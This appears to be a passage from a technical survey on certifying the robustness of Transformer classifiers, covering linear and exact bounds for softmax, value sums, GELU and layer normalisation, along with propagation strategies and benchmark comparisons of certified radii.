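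For the weight on one token, flipping the sign of all the other scores gives a function $f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ that rises in every variable. If $x_j$ ranges over $[l_j, u_j]$, then $f$ is smallest at the corner $l = (l_1, \dots, l_n)$ and largest at the opposite corner $u$. The lower plane passes through the graph of $f$ at $l$:

$$f(l) + \sum_j m_j (x_j - l_j).$$

Each slope $m_j$ is the smaller of the partial derivative of $f$ at $l$ in direction $j$ and the slope of the chord along the box edge that leaves $l$ in that direction. The upper plane passes through the graph at $u$, and its slopes follow the same rule with the derivatives and edges at $u$.

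Each slope depends on only one corner and one edge, so the construction takes little computation. Zhang, Shen and colleagues need only $2n$ cases for $n$ variables. Methods for functions of one variable usually distinguish three cases, according to whether the function is convex, concave or neither over the interval. Extending this directly to $n$ variables would give $3^n$ cases, or about $10^{94}$ for the 197 scores of ViT-Base.

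The GaLileo paper calls its method the first linear relaxation for functions of $n$ variables such as softmax. The tangent planes that Wei and colleagues published in 2023 are also linear functions of all the scores, and the GaLileo experiments don't include them. GaLileo's stated aim is to use the dependencies among the inputs of softmax, but its planes have to hold over the whole score box, in which the scores vary independently, and each weight still has its own pair of planes. Nothing makes the bounds on different weights sum to 1.

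More seriously, the planes as printed are not always sound. Consider the attention weight on the first of two tokens, with scores $s_1$ in $[1, 2]$ and $s_2$ in $[-1, 0]$. The weight is smallest at $(1, 0)$, where it equals 0.731. Raising $s_1$ to 2 increases it by 0.150, and so does lowering $s_2$ to −1. Both chords are flatter than the derivatives at the corner, so the lower plane has a slope of magnitude 0.150 in each score. At $(2, -1)$ it therefore reaches $0.731 + 0.150 + 0.150 = 1.031$, which is above the true weight of 0.953 and above 1, the upper limit for any attention weight.

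The proof adds up the effects of changing one variable at a time, as if each effect were independent of the other variables. Here the two changes together raise the weight by 0.222, not 0.300. The upper planes can fail for a similar reason. With three scores in $[0, 1]$, the upper plane for $a_1$ gives 0.089 at the scores $(0, 1, 1)$, where the true weight is 0.155. The error shrinks roughly with the square of the interval widths, so it may be tiny for narrow score intervals, but even a small error of this kind can invalidate a certificate. Shifting the planes far enough to bound the function everywhere would fix this but make the bounds somewhat looser.

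The published radii are therefore provisional unless the code differs from the formulas, because a lower bound that is too high can overstate a radius. Zhang, Shen and colleagues compare GaLileo with the mixed forward and backward method of Shi and colleagues on text Transformers with four heads and token lengths from 128 to 512. For each model, they took ten correctly classified sentences of fewer than 32 words and searched for the largest radius around each word. The radii in the table are for the L-infinity norm and token length 128, and the ratios and times cover all token lengths and three norms.

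| Data | Layers | 2020 radius | GaLileo radius | Range of ratios | 2020 method, seconds per word | GaLileo, seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 3 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 1.00–1.09 | 5.5–6.5 | 5.6–6.5 |
| SST | 6 | 0.0080 | 0.011 | 1.16–1.38 | 15.4–20.0 | 15.7–19.6 |
| SST | 12 | 0.00035 | 0.00046 | 1.16–1.31 | 52.2–74.1 | 51.8–72.3 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 1.13–1.33 | 5.4–7.5 | 5.4–6.7 |
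| Yelp | 6 | 0.00058 | 0.00085 | 1.45–2.91 | 21.7–33.0 | 20.4–31.1 |

GaLileo takes about as long as the 2020 method and is much faster than tuning product planes by gradient descent. According to the abstract, its radii are up to 3.24 times larger, but the largest ratio in the results is 2.91, and most are below 1.5. In a separate test on Yelp, the advantage didn't change consistently with sentence length.

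The planes also work with zonotopes, but zonotopes need the upper and lower planes to be parallel, which limits the choice of slopes. On Yelp, the combination certified larger radii than DeepT for models with three and twelve layers. For six layers, its radii were slightly larger in the L1 norm and smaller in the other two norms.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues also perturbed up to five words at once, choosing the words with the smallest individual radii. On the three-layer SST model, the L-infinity radius fell from an average of 0.034 for one word to 0.015 for two and 0.006 for five. Part of the drop comes from picking the most vulnerable words.

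### The exact minimum over a score box

For fixed coefficients, *Vertex-Softmax* (May 2026) computes the exact minimum of the whole weighted sum over a score box, using little more than a sort.

Write $y_j = e^{s_j}$. If $s_j$ ranges over $[l_j, h_j]$, then $y_j$ ranges over $[L_j, U_j]$ with $L_j = e^{l_j}$ and $U_j = e^{h_j}$, and

$$F = \frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

Hold every variable fixed except $y_i$. Let $A$ be the sum of the other terms in the numerator and $D$ the sum of the other terms in the denominator. Then

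$$F = \frac{c_i y_i + A}{y_i + D}, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i} = \frac{c_i D - A}{(y_i + D)^2}.$$

The sign of the derivative doesn't depend on $y_i$, so $F$ is increasing, decreasing or constant as $y_i$ moves across its interval, and one of the two end points minimises $F$ over that interval. Starting from any minimiser over the box, we can move its coordinates to such end points one at a time. No step increases $F$, so the corner we reach is also a minimiser.

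A box has $2^n$ corners, or about $2 \times 10^{59}$ for 197 scores, so checking them all is out of the question. To narrow them down, let $\rho$ be the minimum of $F$. Since $F \ge \rho$ everywhere in the box and the denominator is positive,

$$\sum_j (c_j - \rho)\, y_j \ge 0,$$

with equality at any minimiser. A minimiser of $F$ must therefore also minimise this linear sum, in which each variable has its own separate term. A term with $c_j < \rho$ is smallest at $y_j = U_j$, and one with $c_j > \rho$ is smallest at $y_j = L_j$. If $c_j = \rho$, the term is zero whatever $y_j$ is, so we may choose $U_j$.

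After sorting the coefficients from smallest to largest, some minimiser thus has its first $m$ scores at their upper ends and all the rest at their lower ends. The threshold $m$ can be anything from 0 to $n$, which leaves $n + 1$ candidates. This completes the proof. (Unless all the coefficients are equal, $\rho$ lies strictly between the smallest and the largest, so the candidates $m = 0$ and $m = n$ are never the best.)

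Ataei explains the same result using the derivative of $F$ with respect to the score $s_j$, which is $a_j (c_j - F)$. Raising a score moves the weighted average towards that token's coefficient, so the average decreases when we raise the scores of tokens whose coefficients are below it and lower the scores of those above it.

In the running example, the coefficients are already sorted, and the four candidates are:

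| $m$ | Scores | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $3/3 = 1$ |
| 1 | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $3/(e + 2) = 0.636$ |
| 2 | $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(e + 2)/(2e + 1) = 0.733$ |
| 3 | $(1, 1, 1)$ | $3e/3e = 1$ |

The minimum is 0.636. The sum constraint alone closes two thirds of the distance between this value and the 0.466 from separate intervals.

The algorithm sorts the coefficients and subtracts the largest $h_j$ from every score bound to prevent overflow. It then computes running totals of $U_j$ and $c_j U_j$ from the front of the list and of $L_j$ and $c_j L_j$ from the back. Each candidate is a ratio of sums of these totals, so one pass evaluates all of them. The sort dominates the running time, which grows as $n \log n$. Negating the coefficients, running the same algorithm and negating the result gives an upper bound on $F$.

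*Vertex-Softmax* checks the solver against a search through every corner for 8, 12 and 16 scores. The results differ by less than $5 \times 10^{-7}$, about what 32-bit arithmetic would produce. With 16 scores, the solver takes 0.4 milliseconds and the full search takes 114 milliseconds. Because rounding can push a result slightly above the true minimum, the paper also describes a version that rounds every step in the safe direction, but the reported experiments use ordinary arithmetic.

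No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score intervals can give a larger lower bound, because a sound lower bound can't exceed $F$ at any point in the box, including where $F$ is smallest.

### Synthetic comparison

*Vertex-Softmax* compares the exact solver with the LSE bounds of Wei and colleagues on synthetic attention problems with 4 to 128 scores, at a radius of 0.02 and with 600 trials for each size. It also compares them with GaLileo for up to 16 scores, using a reimplementation because the original code isn't public. The table gives the average lower bound on the margin, and the last two columns give the average distance from that bound to the lowest margin an attack found.

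| Scores | LSE bound | GaLileo-style bound | Exact bound | Distance to attack, LSE | Distance to attack, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.270 | −0.216 | −0.202 | 0.525 | 0.456 |
| 8 | −0.428 | −0.362 | −0.337 | 0.589 | 0.497 |
| 16 | −0.539 | −0.460 | −0.428 | 0.632 | 0.521 |
| 32 | −0.587 | — | −0.466 | 0.653 | 0.532 |
| 64 | −0.639 | — | −0.509 | 0.671 | 0.541 |
| 128 | −0.667 | — | −0.532 | 0.677 | 0.543 |

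The exact bound is the highest in every row, as the theory guarantees when the other bounds are sound. It is also the fastest to compute, 2 to 24 times faster than the LSE bounds, with the largest speedup at 128 scores. For 16 scores, the exact solver took 0.03 seconds and the GaLileo-style code took 19 seconds.

Yet the exact solver removes only 13% to 20% of the distance to the attack. Weak attacks may explain some of what remains, but the rest comes from parts of the bound other than softmax. Over all 600 trials, the exact solver raised the certified rate from 12.8% to 18.0% with four scores and from 2.3% to 5.3% with eight. With 16 scores it certified 0.7% and the LSE bounds none, and with 32 or more neither method certified anything. The comparison doesn't include the substitution of Shao and colleagues, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement the sum constraint alone would have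 brought.

### Correlated scores and varying values

The solver's result is exact only for fixed coefficients and scores that vary independently within a box. In a real head, the same pixels and the same query affect many scores. If one pixel $x$ in $[0, 1]$ set all three scores of the example to $x$, every weight would always be $\tfrac13$ and $F$ would always be 1. The solver would still return 0.636, because the scores $(1, 0, 0)$ are in the box.

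Linear bounds can be tighter in such a case. Backsubstituting the LSE planes to the pixel gives a lower bound of 0.853, and replacing $a_2$ first raises it to 0.884. These planes are looser than the exact solver over the box, but they keep the scores as functions of the pixel, so most of the changes cancel. The solver returns only a number, so its part of the backsubstitution stops at the scores. Computing both bounds and keeping the larger therefore makes sense, and *Vertex-Softmax* does this for its more complete networks.

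Values are a separate difficulty because they also change with the image. Since attention weights are never negative, the verifier can stay sound by replacing each varying coefficient with its lower bound before it calls the solver. But this ignores any link between a token's score and its value. Suppose the first of two tokens has score $x$ and coefficient $2 - x$, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, and the second has score 0 and coefficient 0. The first token's lowest coefficient is 1 and its lowest weight is 0.269, so the solver returns 0.269. The true minimum is higher, at 0.731, because the coefficient is lowest at $x = 1$ while the weight is lowest at $x = -1$.

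Ataei uses an example like this to prove that no method can get a better bound from the intervals for scores and values alone. If one pixel set the score and a different pixel set the coefficient, the intervals would be the same as before, but the true minimum would be 0.269. A method that uses only the intervals has the same input in both cases, so it must return a bound that holds for both. A tighter bound requires information about how scores and values vary together.

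*Vertex-Softmax* measures how much each of these effects contributes to the remaining looseness on some tiny networks, using a dense grid of inputs to estimate the true minimum. With one query token, the exact solver's bound was 0.205 too low on average. Treating the scores as independent accounted for 0.048 of this and the bounds on the values for 0.157. With two query tokens and a residual connection, the average gap was 0.379, of which treating the scores as independent accounted for 0.228. The other 0.151 came from minimising the sum for each query token separately, which can combine the two tokens' worst cases even when no single image produces both.

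## Carrying the bounds through a head and the whole network

In a real attention head, the value vectors change with the image, as the attention weights do. A verifier therefore has to bound the products of the two, join the heads' outputs, add the result to the tokens, and then bound the feed-forward part and the normalisations, layer after layer. Most of these steps are easier to bound than softmax, but the bounds can still become too loose for a certificate if the verifier replaces linear functions with intervals too early. Keeping the linear functions takes a lot of memory when every pixel can change.

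### The weighted sum of values

Take two tokens whose scores both lie in $[0, 1]$, so that each attention weight lies in $[0.269, 0.731]$. Let one coordinate of the value vector lie in $[0.9, 1.1]$ for the first token and in $[1.9, 2.1]$ for the second, and suppose that scores and values vary independently. Multiplying the intervals and adding the upper ends gives

$$0.731 \cdot 1.1 + 0.731 \cdot 2.1 = 2.339.$$

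This is more than either value can be, although a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. The bound assumes that both weights are 0.731 at once. The true maximum is $0.269 \cdot 1.1 + 0.731 \cdot 2.1 = 1.831$.

Subtracting 1.5 from both values before bounding and adding it back afterwards fixes this. Like the constant $\lambda$ of the previous section, the shift is exact because the weights sum to 1. The shifted values lie in $[-0.6, -0.4]$ and $[0.4, 0.6]$. The first is now always negative, so its product is largest when its weight is smallest:

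$$1.5 + 0.269 \cdot (-0.4) + 0.731 \cdot 0.6 = 1.831.$$

The lower bound improves in the same way, from 0.753 to the true minimum of 1.169. Any constant between 1.1 and 1.9 would give the same two bounds.

With more tokens, a shift rarely gives the exact range, but it can tighten the bounds even more. Suppose 197 tokens have scores in $[0, 1]$ and one value coordinate equals 10 for all of them. The output is then always 10, but bounding each attention weight separately places it between 3.7 and 26.9. Subtracting 10 first gives the exact answer. One can move the constant from the bias of the value matrix to the bias of the matrix that follows the heads without changing the function the network computes, so the shift adds no computation when the verifier runs.

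For linear bounds, Shi and colleagues treat the weighted sum as another inner product and use the same planes as for the scores. With a weight $a$ in $[l_a, h_a]$ and a value $v$ in $[l_v, h_v]$, the lower plane is

$$a v \ge l_v\, a + l_a\, v - l_a l_v.$$

The coefficient of $v$ is never negative, so backsubstitution always continues with the lower function for the value. The coefficient of $a$ can have either sign, and its magnitude multiplies any looseness in the softmax bounds. Shifting the values close to zero therefore reduces the effect of loose softmax bounds. The shift doesn't change the plane's gap, which depends only on the widths of the two intervals.

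The order of operations also affects the gap. A head has 64 output coordinates, and a later bound usually needs only one weighted sum of them, with coefficients $\eta$. If the verifier relaxes all 64 products for a token separately, the mean gap is proportional to $\sum_m |\eta_m| r_m$, where $r_m$ is the half-width of value coordinate $m$. If it combines the coordinates first and relaxes the single product of $a$ and $\eta \cdot v$, the mean gap is proportional to the half-width of $\eta \cdot v$. This half-width is never larger than that sum and can be much smaller, because the coordinates all depend on the same pixels. By the earlier estimate for random weights, the gap would shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt{64} = 8$. However, each new $\eta$ needs its own intervals for $\eta \cdot v$.

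### Joining heads and adding residuals

Joining the heads involves no approximation, because the verifier concatenates their bounds and the matrix that follows is linear. All the heads depend on the same pixels, so their contributions can cancel. The verifier should therefore keep each head's output as a pair of linear functions until it has applied this matrix.

The same applies to the residual connection, which adds a token to a function of itself. Suppose a token coordinate $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and the attention branch returns a number $g$ with

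$$-0.8x - 0.1 \le g \le -0.8x + 0.1.$$

The interval for $g$ is $[-0.9, 0.9]$, and adding the interval for $x$ gives $[-1.9, 1.9]$. Adding $x$ to the linear bounds on $g$ instead gives $0.2x - 0.1 \le x + g \le 0.2x + 0.1$, so the sum lies in $[-0.3, 0.3]$. The interval result is looser because it ignores that the branch mostly cancels the token. If the branch had a slope of $+0.8$, both methods would give $[-1.9, 1.9]$, so how much looser intervals are depends on how often trained branches partly cancel their tokens.

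In backsubstitution, a bound with coefficients $\lambda$ on the sum continues along both paths. One copy of $\lambda$ goes straight to the token, and the other goes back through the branch and reaches the same token with different coefficients. The verifier has to add the two sets of coefficients before it moves on to the layer below, because any cancellation between them happens in that addition.

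### The feed-forward part

If the feed-forward part uses ReLU, as in the networks of Shi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, the lines from the first section are enough. Vision Transformers normally use GELU, which multiplies its input by the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(y) = y\,\Phi(y).$$

Its second derivative is $(2 - y^2)$ times the normal density, so the function is convex between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ and concave outside. If the input interval lies within the convex part, the chord between the end points is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. For $y$ in $[-1, 1]$, with the tangent at zero, this gives

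$$0.5y \;\le\; \mathrm{GELU}(y) \;\le\; 0.5y + 0.341.$$

The two lines are 0.341 apart everywhere. For ReLU on the same interval, the lines are 0.5 apart at zero, so GELU's smoothness makes it slightly easier to bound here. If the interval lies within one of the concave parts, the chord becomes the lower bound and the tangent the upper bound.

If an interval contains an inflection point, the chord may not be a sound upper bound. For $y$ in $[-5, -1]$, the chord is at $-0.079$ when $y = -3$, but the function is higher, at $-0.004$. A sound upper line starts at the right end point and touches the curve in its concave part, near $y = -1.66$. The point of contact has no simple formula. Shi and colleagues have the same problem with tanh and find the point by binary search, which would work for GELU too.

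### Layer normalisation

For a token with $D$ coordinates, layer normalisation consists of a centring step, a standard deviation and a division:

$$u_i = z_i - \frac1D \sum_j z_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1D \sum_i u_i^2 + \delta}, \qquad \text{output}_i = g_i \frac{u_i}{\sigma} + b_i.$$

Here $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $g_i$ and $b_i$ are learned. The centring step is linear, so bounds pass through it exactly. The division is hard to bound because $\sigma$ depends on every coordinate of the token, including the one in the numerator.

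Shi and colleagues bound the division by splitting it into squares, a sum, a square root, a reciprocal and a product. They bound each square above by a chord and below by a tangent. The tangent must not fall below zero on the interval, or the input to the square root might be negative. If the interval $[l, h]$ for $u_i$ is positive, the tangent must touch the curve at a point no greater than $2l$, so the right choice is the smaller of $2l$ and the midpoint. The paper's appendix prints the larger of the two, presumably by mistake. If the interval contains zero, the only permitted tangent is the constant zero, and the coordinate then adds nothing to the lower bound on the variance.

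A token with four coordinates shows how loose the bound can be. Let the centred coordinates be $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and let each move by up to 0.5. The first coordinate then lies in $[0.5, 1.5]$, and so does $\sigma$, ignoring $\delta$. Dividing the intervals gives an upper bound of 3 on their ratio, but the true maximum is 1.41. If each coordinate can move by up to 1, the lower bound on the variance drops to zero and only $\delta$ keeps the bound on the ratio finite. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, that bound is 632, while the true maximum is 1.63.

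A verifier could limit the looseness by using a constant bound on $|u_i|/\sigma$ whenever the chain gives something worse. The centred coordinates sum to zero, so a large $u_i$ forces the others away from zero and raises $\sigma$. The ratio therefore never exceeds $\sqrt{D - 1}$, which is 1.73 for four coordinates and 27.7 for the 768 of ViT-Base. Shi and colleagues don't describe such a cap, and 27.7 would still be a very loose bound for most coordinates.

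They instead removed the division from the network, kept the centring and the learned scale and offset, and trained new models this way. The next table compares their models with standard ones. The radii are averages, measured in the L2 norm, for a change to one word. The last two columns give them as a share of the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction.

| Data | Layers | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, no division | Radius, standard | Radius, no division | Share, standard | Share, no division |
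|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 0.019 | 0.483 | 0.13% | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.016% | 14% |
| SST | 1 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 0.013 | 0.454 | 0.082% | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 0.003 | 0.315 | 0.017% | 50% |

Removing the division lowers accuracy by at most half a point on Yelp and raises it slightly on SST. The certified radius becomes 25 to about 100 times as large. This understates the improvement, because the nearest word that flips the prediction is about 15 to 25 times further away in the standard models. As a share of that distance, the radius grows by a factor of several hundred or more.

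Removing the division may reduce accuracy more in larger networks. Shi and colleagues also trained models with no layer normalisation at all, and these had nearly the same accuracy and certified radii as the models without division. Networks of one or two layers evidently don't need normalisation much, but a 12-layer Vision Transformer may need it more. A certificate for a network retrained without the division also doesn't apply to the original. Later work has mostly avoided the division too. The one- to six-layer models of Liu and colleagues omit it, and the image models in *Vertex-Softmax* have no layer normalisation.

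### Forward, backward and mixed propagation

Forward propagation works in the opposite direction to backsubstitution. It keeps two linear functions of the input for every quantity and computes each new pair from the earlier ones. One pass through the network is enough because these functions also give the intervals that later relaxations need.

Forward bounds are looser, however, because forward propagation fixes each quantity's bounds before later layers combine it with others. Let $x$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, let $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with the bounds $0 \le u \le (x+1)/2$, and let the next layer compute $y_1 = u + x$ and $y_2 = u$. Backsubstitution reduces $y_1 - y_2$ to $u + x - u = x$, which lies in $[-1, 1]$. Forward propagation computes the upper bound on the difference by subtracting the lower function for $y_2$ from the upper function for $y_1$. This gives $(3x+1)/2 - 0$, which reaches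 2 at $x = 1$.

Shi and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the weight matrices. When forward bounds pass through a linear layer with weights $W$, the difference between the upper and lower functions gets multiplied by $|W|$, so nothing can cancel. Backsubstitution multiplies its coefficients by $W$ itself, with positive and negative entries. (The appendix's formula for a whole layer can't be right as printed, since it starts from a difference of zero and only ever multiplies it.)

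Backsubstitution gives tighter bounds but needs more computation, especially in a Transformer, where it takes $O(m^2 n^2)$ coefficient matrices for $m$ sub-layers and $n$ tokens.

Shi and colleagues use forward propagation inside attention and backsubstitution everywhere else. To bound a quantity, the verifier works back to the nearest earlier attention layer and substitutes the linear functions of the input that the forward pass has already computed for that layer's output, so it doesn't have to continue through the earlier layers. Each token is processed separately between two attention layers, so the backward part needs $O(m^2 n)$ matrices. The forward part adds $O(mn)$, so the total is $O(m^2 n)$.

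To compare the three methods, Shi and colleagues used networks with hidden sizes reduced by 75%, because full backsubstitution was too demanding for the larger ones. They perturbed one word at a time and measured the average certified radius and the computation time in seconds:

| Data | Norm | Forward: radius | Time | Backward: radius | Time | Mixture: radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
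| Yelp | L1 | 2.173 | 12.6 | 3.737 | 141.4 | 3.729 | 24.0 |
| Yelp | L2 | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.946 | 26.0 |
| Yelp | L-infinity | 0.084 | 12.6 | 0.136 | 143.9 | 0.136 | 26.4 |
| SST | L1 | 1.592 | 13.7 | 1.961 | 177.6 | 1.961 | 26.5 |
| SST | L2 | 0.366 | 12.6 | 0.439 | 178.8 | 0.439 | 24.3 |
| SST | L-infinity | 0.050 | 14.6 | 0.061 | 181.3 | 0.061 | 24.3 |

The mixture is five to seven times faster than full backsubstitution, and its radius is at most 0.2% smaller. Forward propagation alone takes about half as long as the mixture, but its radii are 17% to 42% smaller than those from backsubstitution. The paper doesn't give the number of layers in these networks. The mixture rules out some cancellation at every attention layer, so the gap between its radius and backsubstitution's might be larger in deeper networks.

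### Why images lose most of the saving

The count of $O(m^2 n)$ assumes that only a few words change, because each forward matrix has one column for each coordinate of the changed words. Shi and colleagues justify this by noting that an attack on text has to leave most words alone to go unnoticed. When every pixel can change, there are as many forward matrices as before, but each is $n$ times as wide, so the work grows with $n^2$ again. The mixture still avoids repeated passes through the earlier attention layers, which helps in deep networks.

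For ViT-Base, the tokens after one sub-layer have $197 \cdot 768 = 151{,}296$ coordinates. If only one patch of 768 pixel values can change, storing a lower and an upper function for every coordinate in 32-bit numbers takes 0.93 gigabytes. If all 150,528 pixel values can change, it takes 182 gigabytes, and the scores in a single layer take another 561 gigabytes. A verifier could compute these functions in pieces and discard them after use, but would have to recompute them whenever a later bound needed them.

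Full backsubstitution needs less memory at any one time. A single bound has 151,296 coefficients at each layer, however many pixels change. But backsubstitution has to start separately from the input of every nonlinear operation, because each input needs an interval. ViT-Base has about 7.3 million GELUs in its feed-forward parts and another 5.6 million attention scores. The last layer takes slightly less work. The class scores depend only on the class token, so the verifier can skip that layer's queries and feed-forward computations for the other 196 tokens.

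Backsubstitution took Shao and colleagues an average of 14 seconds per image on a five-layer Vision Transformer with all pixels allowed to change. That network has about 700,000 parameters, 81 tokens and 2,000 input pixels. ViT-Base has more than 100 times as many parameters and 75 times as many pixel values. Shao and colleagues describe even the pre-trained models for their own task as too large to certify.

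### How certified radii shrink with depth

The main experiments of Shi and colleagues show how the looseness builds up over whole networks. The first section gave their L-infinity radii for Yelp. In the L2 norm, the averages for a single changed word are:

| Data | Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest word that flips the prediction | Linear bounds as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
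| Yelp | 1 | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST | 3 | $6.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

As depth increases from one layer to three, the radius certified with linear bounds shrinks by a factor of 6.7 on Yelp and 2.6 on SST, while the radius certified with interval bounds shrinks by a factor of about 400,000 on both. The distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction hardly changes, which suggests that most of the decline comes from looser bounds rather than more fragile networks.

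The interval radii are identical in all three norms, because bounding each coordinate separately replaces every ball with the L-infinity box of the same radius. Linear bounds certify larger radii in the norms with smaller balls. For the one-layer Yelp model, the linear radius is 140 times the interval radius in the L-infinity norm and 5,800 times in the L1 norm.

Shi and colleagues conclude that their bounds are similar in quality to those for simpler networks, where the upper limit on the radius was typically about ten times the certified radius. That conclusion is fair for the SST models and for the one-layer Yelp model, but with three layers on Yelp, the ratio is 15 in the L2 norm, about 30 in the L-infinity norm and 53 in the L1 norm.

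Shi and colleagues also checked whether the certified radii indicate which words matter to the prediction. They tested this only in one-layer models, where the bounds are tightest, by computing a radius for each word and dividing it by the length of the word's vector. More important words should have smaller results. SST includes human ratings of single words from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), so the distance from the neutral rating of 2 gives an independent measure of importance. Over 100 sentences, the words with the smallest certified radii had an average distance of 0.57, and those with the largest had 0.01. When they ranked the words by the size of the gradient instead, the averages were 0.47 and 0.40. The gradient describes the network only very close to the original sentence, whereas the certified radius accounts for a whole region around it.

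### Inserting the exact softmax bound

*Vertex-Softmax* describes Vertex-CROWN, which uses the exact softmax solver from the previous section to build a complete bound on the margin. The version for networks with a feed-forward part works on a single Transformer layer without layer normalisation.

The verifier starts at the output and uses ordinary backsubstitution to bound the margin over one rival class by a linear function of the tokens just after the attention part,

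$$\text{margin} \ge \beta + \sum_i \gamma_i \cdot z'_i.$$

Each of these tokens is the sum of the earlier token, a bias and the outputs of the heads:

$$z'_i = z_i + b_O + \sum_h W_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j.$$

After substitution, the attention weight $a^h_{ij}$ has the coefficient $\gamma_i \cdot W_h v^h_j$, the weighted sum of value coordinates that a verifier can form before relaxing anything. In a one-layer network this coefficient is an affine function of the pixels, so its exact minimum over the box is easy to compute. The verifier passes this minimum to the solver in place of the varying coefficient.

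The verifier also computes an interval for every score and then runs the solver once for each head and each query token. It adds the results to $\beta$ and to the minimum of $\sum_i \gamma_i \cdot (z_i + b_O)$. The total is a sound lower bound on the margin.

For the two-token example at the start of this section, the solver finds the exact range, 1.169 to 1.831, without a shift, because real softmax weights always sum to 1. But Vertex-CROWN doesn't follow the rule for residual connections. It minimises the contributions of the original tokens and the attention part separately and adds the two minimums, instead of adding the two functions first and minimising their sum. As a result, the bound is no tighter when the attention part cancels some of a token's change.

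The procedure therefore also runs ordinary CROWN through the whole network. CROWN keeps both branches as functions of the pixels but has looser softmax bounds. For each rival class, the procedure keeps the larger of the two lower bounds, and it certifies an image if this larger bound is positive for every rival. The larger bound can come from one method for some rivals and from the other for the rest, so the combination may certify an image that neither could certify alone.

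Which bound is better depends on the radius. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, *Vertex-Softmax* compares the combined bound with CROWN alone on 358 correctly classified images. The combined bound was higher for 31% of the images at a radius of 0.01 and for 99.7% at 0.02. A larger radius widens the score intervals, which loosens CROWN's softmax planes faster than it loosens the exact solver's bound.

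The combined method took 1.13 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 0.11 seconds for CROWN alone. With nine rival classes, four heads and 16 query tokens, the solver handles 576 problems, which take an estimated 0.0002 seconds in total. Nearly all the extra time goes into computing the score intervals, the value coefficients and the linear bound for the later part of the network.

The layers after attention can also limit how tight the bound is. In a test on tiny networks with a ReLU layer after attention, relaxing the ReLUs alone made the margin bound 0.625 too low on average. The solver can't recover any of this loss, because it occurs before the solver receives the softmax problem. In a deeper network, the values would no longer be affine functions of the pixels, so the coefficients would become loose as well.

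## Tightening an inconclusive result

Suppose the verifier can only show that the margin over some rival class is at least −0.4. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls this outcome "unknown", since the network may still be robust. One can then look for an image that changes the prediction, or use more computation to tighten the bound.

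### Try an attack first

An attack needs little computation, and if it succeeds there is no certificate to find. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, and clips any pixel that has left the box. It then repeats these steps from the new image. PGD can also start from the image where the verifier's linear bound on the margin is lowest. Evaluating the network on that image takes one forward pass.

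*Beta-CROWN* (2021), which introduced a verifier for ReLU networks, skips verification for images that a 200-step PGD attack already breaks. Such attacks also give an upper bound on how many images any sound verifier can certify. For one network with sigmoid activations, an earlier verifier reportedly certified 96 of 100 images. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* points out that only 92 of the 100 images withstood PGD, so at least four of the certificates must be wrong.

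### Tune every slope

Most relaxations have free parameters, such as the lower slope for a ReLU. *Fast and Complete* (2020) tunes these slopes together by gradient ascent on the final bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. Later papers applied the same approach to product planes.

For example, let $x$ lie in $[-1, 1]$ and let the margin be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2$, which equals $|x|/2$ and has a minimum of 0. Replacing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with the line $sx$ gives the lower bound $(s - \tfrac12)x$. The area rule sets $s$ to 0 or 1, and both give a minimum of −0.5. Setting $s = \tfrac12$ gives the exact minimum, 0.

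In a Vision Transformer, the free choices include the points where tangents touch the exponentials and reciprocals inside softmax, and the weights that mix the planes bounding each product. GELU also has a free tangent point. If its input interval contains zero, the chord is a sound upper bound, and the lower line may touch the curve anywhere between two limits found by binary search.

*Vertex-Softmax* compares α-CROWN with plain CROWN and with its own exact softmax solver on small attention blocks. The table gives certified rates in per cent. The first two rows cover 24 trials each, and the other two use a block with several heads and a residual connection.

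| Block | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Exact softmax solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, width 16 | 0.05 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| 4 tokens, width 32 | 0.03 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Residual block | 0.03 | 31.3 | 41.0 | 33.7 |
| Residual block | 0.05 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 16.3 |

Tuning took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds per trial, between 9 and 22 times as long as plain CROWN. The exact solver took less than 0.1 seconds and did better in three of the four rows, so replacing a loose relaxation can help more than tuning it. In the first row, though, the solver certified four trials that α-CROWN missed and α-CROWN certified one that the solver missed, so running both would have certified 16 of the 24.

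### Split the problem into cases

If tuning isn't enough, the verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem and certifies each part separately. The verifier picks a quantity $y$ inside the network with interval $[l, h]$ and a point $p$ between the ends, then creates one subproblem with $y \le p$ and another with $y \ge p$. The narrower intervals allow tighter relaxations. The verifier discards a subproblem once its bound is positive, splits the others again, and certifies the prediction when none are left.

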